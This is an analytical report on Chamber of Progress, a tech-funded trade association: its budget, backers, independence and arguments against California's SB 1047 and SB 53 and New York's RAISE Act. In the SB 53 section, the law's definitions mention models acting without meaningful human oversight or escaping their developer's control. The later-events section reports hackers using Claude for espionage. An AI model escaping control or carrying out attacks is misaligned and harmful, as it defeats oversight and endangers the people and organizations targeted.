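# Chamber of Progress and its positions on AI regulation

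## What is Chamber of Progress, and who pays for it?

Chamber of Progress is an American non-profit trade association that technology companies fund to represent their common interests. It is based in McLean, Virginia, and lobbies on antitrust, content moderation, self-driving cars, copyright and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. It calls itself center-left and mainly addresses Democrats. Its founder and chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, used to lead Google's US policy strategy team.

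In 2024 the group opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models, and it has since opposed other state bills aimed at AI developers. Debates over these bills often refer to frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually identify them by a compute threshold, a number of training operations (such as 10^26) above which the law applies. The debates also refer to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and to federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes an example of preemption, a bipartisan 2026 House draft that would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and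 require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

### The founder and the launch

Kovacevich had worked in Democratic politics and corporate lobbying. According to *About Adam*, a page on his website, he was a spokesman for Representative Cal Dooley of California, a founder of the moderate New Democrat Coalition, and for Senator Joe Lieberman, both in the Senate and in Lieberman's 2004 presidential campaign. He was also a spokesman for Inez Tenenbaum, who ran for the Senate in South Carolina that year. Before joining Google, he was communications director at the Information Technology Industry Council, another tech trade association.

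He joined Google in January 2007 and stayed for 12 years, eventually running a team of 15. According to The Washington Times (2021), he was the company's seventh hire in Washington. The projects he lists from that time include one to conclude the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust investigation of Google's search and advertising practices, and campaigns to get the company's big acquisitions past regulators. He also lists creating advocacy organizations on subjects such as copyright and the consumer benefits of disruptive technology.

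Kovacevich left Google in 2019 and became head of government relations for North America and the Asia-Pacific at Lime, the shared-scooter company. He incorporated Chamber of Progress in November 2020, while still at Lime, and announced it on 29 March 2021, two months into the Biden administration. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* interpreted the timing as a deliberate response to the center-left having just taken power. Kovacevich told Axios that tech's long political honeymoon had ended five or six years earlier and that "the next step is marriage counseling." He promised work on income inequality, the safety net and climate change alongside the industry's older concerns, such as competition law and Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

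### The budget

The group is a Virginia nonstock corporation, tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6), the part of the US tax code that covers business leagues. Its backers cannot deduct their payments as charitable donations, and it does not have to disclose their names publicly. The annual figures below come from ProPublica's *Chamber Of Progress*, a database page drawn from the group's tax returns. The 2024 return was the latest there in January 2026.

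| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2021 | 10.6 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| 2022 | 29.9 | 24.2 | 10.3 |
| 2023 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 12.4 |
| 2024 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 14.0 |

Nearly all of the 2024 revenue, $9.5 million, was program-service revenue, the line on which trade associations normally report dues. The group paid Kovacevich $524,064 that year, up from $369,935 in 2021. It had five employees in October 2021. The 2024 return lists only the better-paid staff, nine people including an economist, a director for the western region and a director of state and local government affairs. The group is small by Washington standards, but it has people assigned to statehouses.

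Chamber of Progress's revenue nearly tripled in 2022 and its spending almost quadrupled, but both fell back to roughly their earlier levels in 2023. A larger payroll cannot explain the jump in spending, because salaries made up only about $1.6 million of the $24.2 million the group spent in 2022. ProPublica's summary figures have no further breakdown. The group had taken a lead in 2021 in opposing a package of House antitrust bills aimed at the largest platforms, so the money may have gone to an advertising campaign against such bills, but this is a guess.

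Public records also do not show who supplied the extra money, because the group does not disclose what each company pays. The launch partners are unlikely to have paid equal shares, since they ranged from Amazon to Getaround, a car-sharing firm, but an even split of the 2021 revenue would come to about $800,000 each. The missing figures matter for judging the group's independence, because an association that gets half its budget from one company depends on that company more than if it got a twentieth.

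### The partners

The group calls its funders "partners." Axios named thirteen at the launch: Amazon, Automattic, DoorDash, Facebook, Getaround, Google, Instacart, Lime, Twitter, Uber, Waymo, Wing and Zillow. PYMNTS, citing Kovacevich's interview with The Hill, also listed Grubhub. Most of these companies sold deliveries, rides or advertising. Alphabet owns three of the thirteen, Google, Waymo and Wing. Apple, Lyft, the delivery-robot maker Nuro, StubHub and Turo joined later.

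By 2025, companies with a direct stake in AI had become much more prominent. Two reports from the end of that October, one by Complete Music Update (2025) and Dayen's *Progressive Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* (2025), together name eight such companies.

| Backer | Stake in AI | Launch partner in 2021? | Status in October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | General-purpose models, cloud computing | Yes | Partner |
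| Apple | Models for its own devices | No | Partner |
| Google | General-purpose models, cloud computing | Yes | Partner |
| Meta | General-purpose models | Yes, as Facebook | "Past or current" backer |
| Midjourney | Image generation | No | Partner |
| Suno | Music generation | No | Partner |
| Nvidia | AI chips | No | Current funder |
| Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) | Venture capital for AI start-ups | No | Funder |

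The accounts differ on Google and Meta. *Adam Kovacevich* (Frost and Lagana, 2022), an interview for a consulting firm's magazine, listed both companies as part of the coalition in October 2022. In June 2024 a Hollywood Reporter article, excerpted by Currier on a copyright blog, named Amazon, Apple and Meta as members. Complete Music Update described Google as a partner in October 2025 and did not mention Meta. Dayen listed Google, Meta and Midjourney as "past or current backers," which doesn't specify who was still paying. Google very probably was. Meta may have left after June 2024, or one journalist may have left it out.

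OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear in any of these lists. This is weak evidence that they have not joined, because reporters usually name only a few famous partners.

Dayen wrote about a case in which the group's position closely matched its backers' interests. Chamber of Progress had written to Michael Kratsios, President Trump's lead science adviser, about the lawsuits that accuse AI companies of training models on copyrighted work without permission. It put the companies' possible liability at up to $1.5 trillion, called this "an existential risk," and argued that the training was fair use, which under US copyright law permits some copying without a license. Copyright holders were suing Meta, Google and Midjourney at the time. On this subject, nobody can tell from the group's conclusions alone whether it is following its principles or its partners' interests. A group that sincerely held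 a broad view of fair use would have written much the same letter, so the overlap does not prove that the three companies dictated it.

### Who decides

Kovacevich addressed this suspicion from the first day, telling Axios that companies would contribute money but would not sit on the board of directors or vote on policies. He said this set the group apart from others in Washington. The group repeated the claim in February 2026, in reply to a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels. It said that its partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions" and that it keeps to its principles "even when our partners disagree," but gave no example of such a disagreement (Chamber of Progress, 2026).

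The directors on the 2024 tax return are Maura Corbett, Julie Samuels, Randall Rothenberg and Hillary Brill. The group pays none of them. Corbett founded the Glen Echo Group, a Washington communications firm, and Samuels was running Tech NYC, a New York industry body, when she joined. A third founding director, Marvin Ammori, had been a legal adviser to Google and Apple. Axios called the three of them "longtime tech policy insiders," although they did not serve on the board as the industry's delegates.

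Under the no-vote rule, a partner company can still stop paying. The group depends on partners for almost all its money, so its staff has reason to keep the largest ones content. The group now has a reserve that it lacked in 2021, which gives it some cushion against that pressure. Its net assets at the end of 2024 would cover about 20 months of spending at that year's rate.

Politico reported on 30 April 2021 that a member of Google's public affairs staff had emailed colleagues that spring asking them to help Chamber of Progress find candidates for a new job. The staff member wrote that Google was in "regular communication" with the group, and Politico called the relationship "fairly cozy." Any trade association talks regularly with the companies that fund it. The recruiting help is more telling, because the group had promoted its independence from its funders when it launched a month earlier.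 The email is evidence of closeness and access, but it contains no instruction about policy.

The group also had a volunteer advisory board, which in 2021 included three serving state legislators: Senator Jeff Bridges of Colorado, Senator Troy Singleton of New Jersey and Assemblymember Blanca Rubio of California. According to The Washington Times, former advisers to President Obama and to Senator Kirsten Gillibrand were also members. Advisory board members don't control the group's positions, but their seats give an association that lobbies state legislatures an ongoing connection with people who vote in them. California and Colorado later became important places for AI legislation. No public evidence connects any of the three legislators' votes on AI with their seats on the board.

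### The argument over "progressive"

Left-wing critics objected to the group's name and self-description within days of the launch. Mother Jones, in *An Ex-Google Lobbyist Who Backed Jim Jordan ...*, described the apparent strategy as backing key parts of the Democratic agenda "in order to fend off tech regulation." Sarah Miller, then executive director of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, called it an "astroturf group," a term for a corporate campaign that poses as a grassroots one. Jane Chung of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called it "a front group for advancing corporate interests in Washington" that hid behind progressive slogans. Critics also pointed out that Kovacevich had donated to Republican as well as Democratic candidates while at Google, and had supported the campaigns of Tom Cotton, a conservative Republican senator and a friend from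 Harvard.

Kovacevich's reply was partly about what "progressive" means. "If you think progressive means reflexively anti-business, we probably won't agree," he said in MediaPost's *Google Veteran Launches Tech Policy Organization*. The group could also cite its support in April 2021 for raising corporate taxes to help pay for the American Jobs Plan, President Biden's infrastructure plan. It also backed the For the People Act and the John Lewis Voting Rights Act, two Democratic bills on access to voting. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, welcomed the group's arrival.

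On labor, however, the group has taken positions that few people in American politics would call progressive. In California it fought proposals to classify some drivers for ride and delivery apps as employees instead of contractors, and it blamed the proposals on "purists within organized labor." Uber, DoorDash and Instacart, all launch partners, stood to bear the cost of that change. When workers at an Amazon warehouse in Alabama voted against forming a union in April 2021, the group criticized "union activists" and, according to Vice, called the result a "progressive story." Amazon was also a partner, so in both cases the group sided with companies that fund it.

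"Front group" is nonetheless an imprecise charge. A front hides who stands behind it, and Chamber of Progress introduced itself as a tech industry coalition and named its backers at the launch, though it did not disclose how much they gave. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a critic of the group, told it that it was honest about being "really the tech companies' Chamber of Commerce", but objected to its name. The more serious criticism is that the group's progressive positions require little sacrifice from its partners. That is true of its support for the John Lewis Voting Rights Act. It is less true of the For the People Act, which would also have required large online platforms to keep public records of political ads. It is not true of the group's support for higher corporate taxes, which profitable partners would have had to pay, and this makes the tax position the best evidence in the group's favor.

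Mike Lux, who chaired the board of the liberal organization American Family Voices, saw no evidence that tech companies would put "any energy or money or muscle" into progressive causes. Campaigning for those causes would require staff and advertising, beyond the press releases needed to endorse them. ProPublica's summary of the group's tax returns does not separate spending on voting rights or corporate taxes from spending on antitrust, so Lux's claim remains untested for the years when the group spent the most.

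## Why did it oppose SB 1047, and do its arguments hold up?

Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047 from March 2024 until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Its main objection throughout was that the bill put legal duties on the companies that build AI models instead of punishing people who use the models to do harm. The bill changed a great deal in those six months, so some of the group's arguments that were fair in March were out of date by August.

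### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The bill still had its original text when the group first wrote to the legislature in March. That text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to "covered models," those trained with more than 10^26 operations or likely to perform about as well as such a model.

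Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination," meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The hazards were a weapon causing mass casualties, a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, the same amount of damage from a model doing things that would be crimes if a human did them, and comparable harms.

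A developer that could make the determination had to certify it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. Other developers could still train their models, but only with protection against theft, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. They also had to hold off on training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm remained.

Wiener amended the bill several times, most heavily in August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), had no safety determination and required developers to take "reasonable care," the ordinary standard in negligence law.

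| | Text current in early March 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs |
| Fine-tuned versions of existing models | Exempt from the determination, as derivative models | Covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million |
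| Main duty | Safety determination before training, or safeguards in its place | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm |
| False statements | Perjury | Existing law on false filings |
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division | Attorney general, yearly outside audits, a nine-member board |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost excluding labor, then 30% | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent threat |

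Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) called the enforcement change that Anthropic had requested the most significant amendment. It said the attorney general could no longer sue before harm was imminent. But the bill's text puts that condition on the civil penalty and not on injunctions, which it lists separately.

### The campaign

Todd O'Boyle, the group's senior director of technology policy, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March. He called the certification requirements "unaccountably broad and hopelessly unworkable" and the dangers they were meant to address "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality" (Chamber of Progress, 2024). He praised one part of the bill, a public computing cluster for AI research called CalCompute, but thought the rest outweighed it.

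The group then built a campaign web page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, which listed other opponents, warned that perjury carries up to four years in prison, and argued that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech. The page also quoted an analysis by Jess Miers, then the group's legal counsel, who wrote that the bill would expose new developers to "severe penalties and enforcement actions" before they knew whether their products were viable. Miers later moved to the University of Akron and argued against the bill at greater length in Techdirt's *SB 1047* while Newsom was deciding whether to sign it.

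On 27 August, the day before the Assembly passed the bill, the group and seven other organizations, including NetChoice, TechFreedom, the Bay Area Council and the R Street Institute, asked Newsom to veto it. In their letter, which NetChoice (2024) published, they acknowledged that Wiener had amended the bill "in good faith" but said that it still "regulates model development instead of misuse." They also complained that CalCompute had shrunk to a feasibility study. This was fair, since the final text only asked a consortium to design a framework for the cluster, although even the first text had made CalCompute depend on future budget money. The group's last contribution was an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

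### Developers or misusers

The misuse approach holds that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate how models are built. The group's complaint accurately described both versions of SB 1047, which placed nearly all of their duties on developers and most of the rest on operators of large computing clusters.

A real argument for the approach is that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot see what a given request is for. The campaign page reprinted an example from Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center. In it, an attacker writes his own malicious code and asks a chatbot only for a polite email, which he uses to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. Ball compared holding the developer responsible to "prosecuting Ford because a Mustang was used in a bank heist." But the example doesn't fit either version of the bill well. The first text counted a capability as hazardous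 only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The final text's cyberattack clause applied only if the model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions for it, and the attack caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

Punishing misusers also works better for some crimes than others. The prospect of prison may deter a fraudster but may not deter someone planning a mass-casualty attack, and a conviction afterwards does nothing for the victims. The developer can test the model before anyone else has it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes a think tank's warning that waiting for concrete harm "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late." The bill also covered damage done by a model acting with little human oversight, in which case there may be no misuser to punish.

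The committee's staff added that Amazon, Google, Meta and four other companies had already promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models before release. This weakens the claim that testing was unreasonable to ask for. It doesn't settle whether the state should penalize inadequate testing, since a company can reasonably test its models and still not want a jury to decide whether it tested them well enough.

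### Certifying a model before it exists

O'Boyle objected that developers would have to rule out hazards before training, when nobody can know what a model will be able to do. He was right that this would be difficult. The Senate Judiciary Committee staff, who were sympathetic to the bill, thought most developers would probably be unable to rule out hazards at that stage.

He went too far in concluding that the provision could "bring covered model development to a halt." The text required developers to determine *whether* they could make a positive determination, and those who could not could still train under the safeguards. The better objection was that those safeguards were vague. Developers had to follow all "covered guidance," which included unspecified industry best practices, and the committee's staff called the language "arguably overly vague."

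The perjury argument is also partly true and partly exaggerated. The campaign page was right that the bill included the penalty, but it also said that a developer could face the charge for failing to imagine every harmful use of its model. As Brookings pointed out, perjury in California requires willfully stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake would not have been enough. Transformer also called it misleading to claim that developers could go to jail for other people's misuse, in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article about SB 53, the narrower bill that followed.

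By late August, amendments had removed most of the basis for this argument. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, an account from one of the bill's sponsors, explained that the amendments dropped the perjury penalty and had developers record specific tests before release instead of before training. The veto letter nonetheless quoted eight members of Congress who had written that it was "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes." Their letter had the same date as Calvin's overview, so they may well have been reading the older text. The final bill required a signed yearly statement describing the remaining risks, including the risk that the developer's own protocol might fail, so developers would not have had to guarantee outcomes.

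### Other people's fine-tuning

The group had a stronger argument when it said that developers would be responsible for what others did to their models. O'Boyle accurately quoted the relevant clause, under which a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data).

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's requirements "not onerous" in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), but they conceded much of this point. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made it a covered model. Yet OpenAI reported that its models' behavior began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text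 that models process). According to leaked figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens. Someone else could therefore change a model substantially with a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to shift responsibility away from the original developer. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety across that range of fine-tuning.

The August amendments narrowed developers' liability by requiring reasonable care and covering only harms that a developer's model had caused or "materially enabled." The final text did not make liability automatic, but the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still compared the bill to holding an engine maker "automatically liable" for any car that someone later built around the engine. It was writing for a business coalition that did not include Chamber of Progress.

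The amendments did not remove the problem for open-weight models, however. Accountable AI's *SB 1047* argued that Meta would be responsible for its own copy of a large Llama model but not for versions that others ran. That is true of the duty to be able to shut a model down. The duty of reasonable care reached further, because developers also had to assess how later modifications might make a model dangerous. (The drafting was odd here. Read literally, a fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap modifications that worried both sides.)

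Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* explained that a company that publishes its model has limited control over what people do with it afterwards. Brookings reported that a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well decide that releasing a dangerous model under those conditions was not reasonable care. So the bill could have discouraged the release of the most capable open-weight models, as Chamber of Progress said. Whether that is a fault in the bill depends on how dangerous those models are.

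### Start-ups and incumbents

The group also argued that SB 1047 would burden new developers and protect established ones. Two hypothetical companies help to test this. One is a start-up that trains a model with 10^24 operations, at a cost of about $1.2 million. The other pays the same price per operation and spends $120 million on a run just over the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

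Under the March text, the large company would be covered whatever it spent. The start-up would use a hundredth of the threshold and would normally be outside the bill. But the definition also covered models that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, and it set no minimum cost, so a cheap model could qualify if training methods became efficient enough. This was very unlikely in early 2024, when by Wiener's account the largest models had used only about 10^25 operations, but it was a legitimate concern for a start-up.

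The final text clearly does not cover the start-up. It drops the performance test, and a state agency could change the operations threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million minimum. The bill still covers the large company. If the company broke the law and caused harm or an imminent threat, it would face a penalty of up to $12 million for a first violation and $36 million for a later one, plus any damages.

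*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the bill's supporters, also concluded that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have "little or no new duties." Brookings went further and cited Miers's sentence about new developers as a misunderstanding of the bill. That criticism is a little harsh if she was writing about the early text. Brookings itself overlooked the performance test when it stated that the original definition depended only on computing power.

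Her later Techdirt article is harder to defend. She predicted that cheaper computing would bring smaller developers under the law within five to ten years. But as prices fall, a training run of a given size gets cheaper and eventually falls below the bill's cost minimum, so the bill no longer covers it. She also described Google's BERT, a small language model from 2018, as a covered model, and said developers still had to make a positive safety determination, a requirement the legislature had removed.

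The argument holds up in an indirect form. Many start-ups build on models from larger companies, and if those companies had responded to the bill by restricting access or keeping their models closed, the start-ups would have been harmed even though the bill placed no duties on them. The veto letter's other complaint, that nobody can establish the "average market price" of cloud computing, matters less because the bill let developers make their own reasonable assessment of the cost.

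### "Entirely theoretical" harms

The Senate Judiciary Committee staff replied to O'Boyle by name. They wrote that the remark that the dangers had "no basis in reality" stood "in direct contrast" to public statements by industry leaders and by prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both supported the bill. Expert concern is a reason to take a risk seriously, but it isn't evidence that the harm has happened, and Wiener himself accepted that the models of the time did not yet have hazardous capabilities. The veto letter was therefore correct that nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties, but this is a weak objection to a law meant to prevent the first such event.

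The signatories also made a scientific argument, quoting a statement that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat. Their source was a press release about a study from the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt. The researchers had asked whether the abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models are really new, and concluded that the models were mostly following instructions and examples in their prompts.

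Even if that conclusion is right, it has little bearing on the bill. Someone who wants help with a pathogen or a cyberattack needs a model that follows instructions well and has absorbed a lot of technical knowledge, whether or not it learned anything independently. Only the bill's clause on models acting with little human oversight comes close to what the researchers studied.

Later events have also weakened the letter's case. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. That November it reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations, and had broken into a few of them. Models have become far more capable since. Neither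 case involved mass casualties, and the espionage would probably not have met the bill's $500 million threshold. But it showed that cyberattacks carried out largely by an AI model were no longer "theoretical", the word the group had used fifteen months earlier.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it selected models by their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security."

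Newsom shared part of the group's position. He worried about innovation and wanted the law to pay more attention to how people use AI. But he rejected the claim that the harms were theoretical. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, said that "safety protocols must be adopted," and disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve." He did not adopt the start-up argument either. The group had warned that the bill would draw small developers in, while Newsom objected that it left smaller models out.

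Newsom's central reason for the veto is closer to what the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition had told him three weeks earlier, that equating size with risk made the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow." The coalition had made the same point to the Senate in the spring. The resemblance doesn't prove that its letter persuaded him, since the objection was common by then, but it gives Chamber of Progress a weaker claim to have influenced the veto than some of its allies have.

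Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), as did Nancy Pelosi, other Democrats in Congress and Andreessen Horowitz. Elon Musk and more than 125 people from the entertainment industry supported it, and Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic thought the benefits of the amended version likely outweighed its harms.

Chamber of Progress said in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) that it had raised its concerns at hearings and throughout the amendment process. Legislative staff quoted its March letter at length. Some of the amendments addressed its complaints, such as its objection to the certification requirement, but larger organizations had made the same complaints, and both chambers passed the bill over the group's objections. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that month that SB 1047 was the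 kind of bill where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was." If he meant it, private conversations mattered more than the published letters, and there is no public account of one between him and the group.

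## Which state AI laws has it fought since, and with what result?

After the SB 1047 veto, Chamber of Progress opposed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which also put duties on developers of frontier models. It was already fighting a Colorado law on AI and discrimination, which it had asked the governor to veto in May 2024. All three became law, but legislators, governors or courts weakened or blocked each one before it took effect.

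### What SB 53 requires

After his veto, Newsom asked a panel of academics and policy experts how California should regulate frontier models, and they reported in June 2025. In April of that year, Wiener's new bill contained only whistleblower protections and a second attempt at CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047, and the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no letters against it. Wiener added duties to disclose safety practices in July, and industry groups then opposed the bill.

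Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law applies to "frontier developers," meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or has started to. Most of the duties fall on "large" ones, whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarized the main duties in its analysis of 11 September:

- A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it.
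- With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.
- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

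A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold only have to publish basic facts about a model in their transparency reports, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

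This law is much milder than SB 1047. It mainly requires companies to disclose their safety promises and keep them. It sets no safety standard of its own and does not forbid companies to release dangerous models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. But nearly all of the duties still fall on developers, so the group's basic complaint about SB 1047 applied again.

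### The group's objections

In an earlier analysis, dated 16 July, the same committee (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) quoted the group's letter at length. The group's best objection was that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies agreed, and cited the ability to "assist in a cyberattack", which the July text counted as a dangerous capability although ordinary software can do that too. The final text counts only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

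The group's complaint about trade secrets was weaker. Companies could redact sensitive material, but the group feared that publishing the "character and justification" of each redaction would give secrets away. It left out the rest of the clause, which required a developer to explain a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction." A company could therefore withhold any explanation that would reveal the secret.

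The group also attacked a provision that the bill no longer contained. It called "an arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold" a flawed way to identify frontier models. The April version had used that test, but the text before the committee in July used 10^26 operations and no dollar figure. The group probably reused a paragraph from an earlier letter. (The committee did add a $100 million test that month, but for a company's annual revenue.)

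The group's underlying point still holds despite the mistake, since a count of operations also measures a model's size rather than its danger. Newsom's panel had advised using compute thresholds as a first filter, if at all. The group wanted a threshold based on capabilities and use. Such a threshold could cover small companies that a compute threshold leaves out, which is hard to reconcile with the group's concern for start-ups. In the same letter, it warned that the bill might miss smaller models with "significant real-world risks" and that safety protocols would burden smaller companies.

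### What the opponents won

Wiener rewrote the bill in early September after talks with Newsom's administration and with others who had a stake in it.

| Provision | July text, with the committee's amendments | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
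| Who can change the thresholds | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Risk assessments for models in internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

The audit requirement lasted less than two months. The committee had added it in July, when its staff compared relying on companies' own assessments to letting students grade their own exams.

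Committee staff wrote that the cuts were meant to address "opposition concerns" but did not say whose. Several of the cuts match requests from the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition, which had taken an "oppose unless amended" position. In July it had asked Wiener to exclude contractors from the whistleblower rules, limit the attorney general's power over the thresholds, accept the "model cards" that companies already publish with new models, and add a test of intent to the ban on misleading statements. He at least partly met all four requests, but he did not grant the coalition's request to give companies 60 days to correct violations.

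Chamber of Progress had asked legislators to reject the bill, and Wiener, who most needed to satisfy Newsom, did not adopt the group's capability threshold. The simpler disclosures and narrower definitions did address some of the group's complaints, so it may deserve some of the credit, but the coalition deserves more.

On 11 September the committee's staff still listed the group as opposed outright, along with the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association. The Business Software Alliance (2025) had also declared outright opposition in August. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) remained opposed unless amended. The staff warned that some organizations might not have had time to update their positions because the latest amendments had gone into print only late the previous week.

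The warning matters little in this case. At that day's hearing, the group's representative, Alicia Priego, only aligned her comments with those of "our fellow associations," according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). All of those who had just spoken were opposed unless amended, so her statement could suggest a softer position. But after the committee approved the bill 12 to 1, the group asked Newsom to veto it, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*.

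The group did not soften its language for the milder bill. It said the "sweeping restrictions" would "chill" entrepreneurship in California, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This is a strong description of a law that mostly requires disclosure. Gutierrez's Los Angeles Times report on the signing, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, quoted the group's complaint that companies would have to prepare for "hypothetical risks." That sentence comes word for word from the July letter, which the group wrote before Wiener cut back the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, another outright opponent, promised after the signing to keep working with the governor, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

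### A divided industry

The leading AI companies did not publicly oppose the bill. Anthropic supported it and told the legislature that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed. Meta called the new law "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was "pleased," although neither had campaigned for it. At the September hearing, Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener replied that he could not speak for them.

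Investors and start-up lobbyists were closer to Chamber of Progress's position. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, which helps fund the group, saw "some thoughtful provisions" for start-ups in the law but objected that it regulated "how the technology is developed." In *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025), the lobby group American Innovators Network likewise warned against regulation "at the model level" and feared 50 different sets of state rules.

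This split is only weak evidence that the group acts independently of its largest backers. If Meta was still funding the group in September 2025, the group asked for a veto of a law that one of its funders later welcomed publicly. But companies often leave opposition to their trade associations and keep their own statements friendly, and Lima-Strong noted that Chamber of Progress and CCIA both had some of these companies as members. Meta's comment also came after the signing, when it had little to gain from complaining.

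Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support the law. It argued that competition could otherwise push companies to cut back their safety work and disclosures. A developer that already publishes a safety framework loses little when the law requires its rivals to do the same.

### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, came from State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. It resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53 did. It required large developers to publish safety plans and keep the risk of harm reasonably low, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

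On 12 May 2025, Chamber of Progress and seven other organizations asked New York's legislative leaders to reject it, in a letter on the website of the R Street Institute (2025). R Street, NetChoice and TechFreedom had also signed the SB 1047 veto letter. The argument was much the same: the state should target "specific misuse of AI" and enforce existing laws.

The signatories objected to yearly independent audits, which the bill did require at that point. California's committee staff described the audits in July as arguably the biggest difference between the RAISE Act and SB 53. (Their September comparison no longer mentions them, so New York's legislators may have dropped them before passing the bill.)

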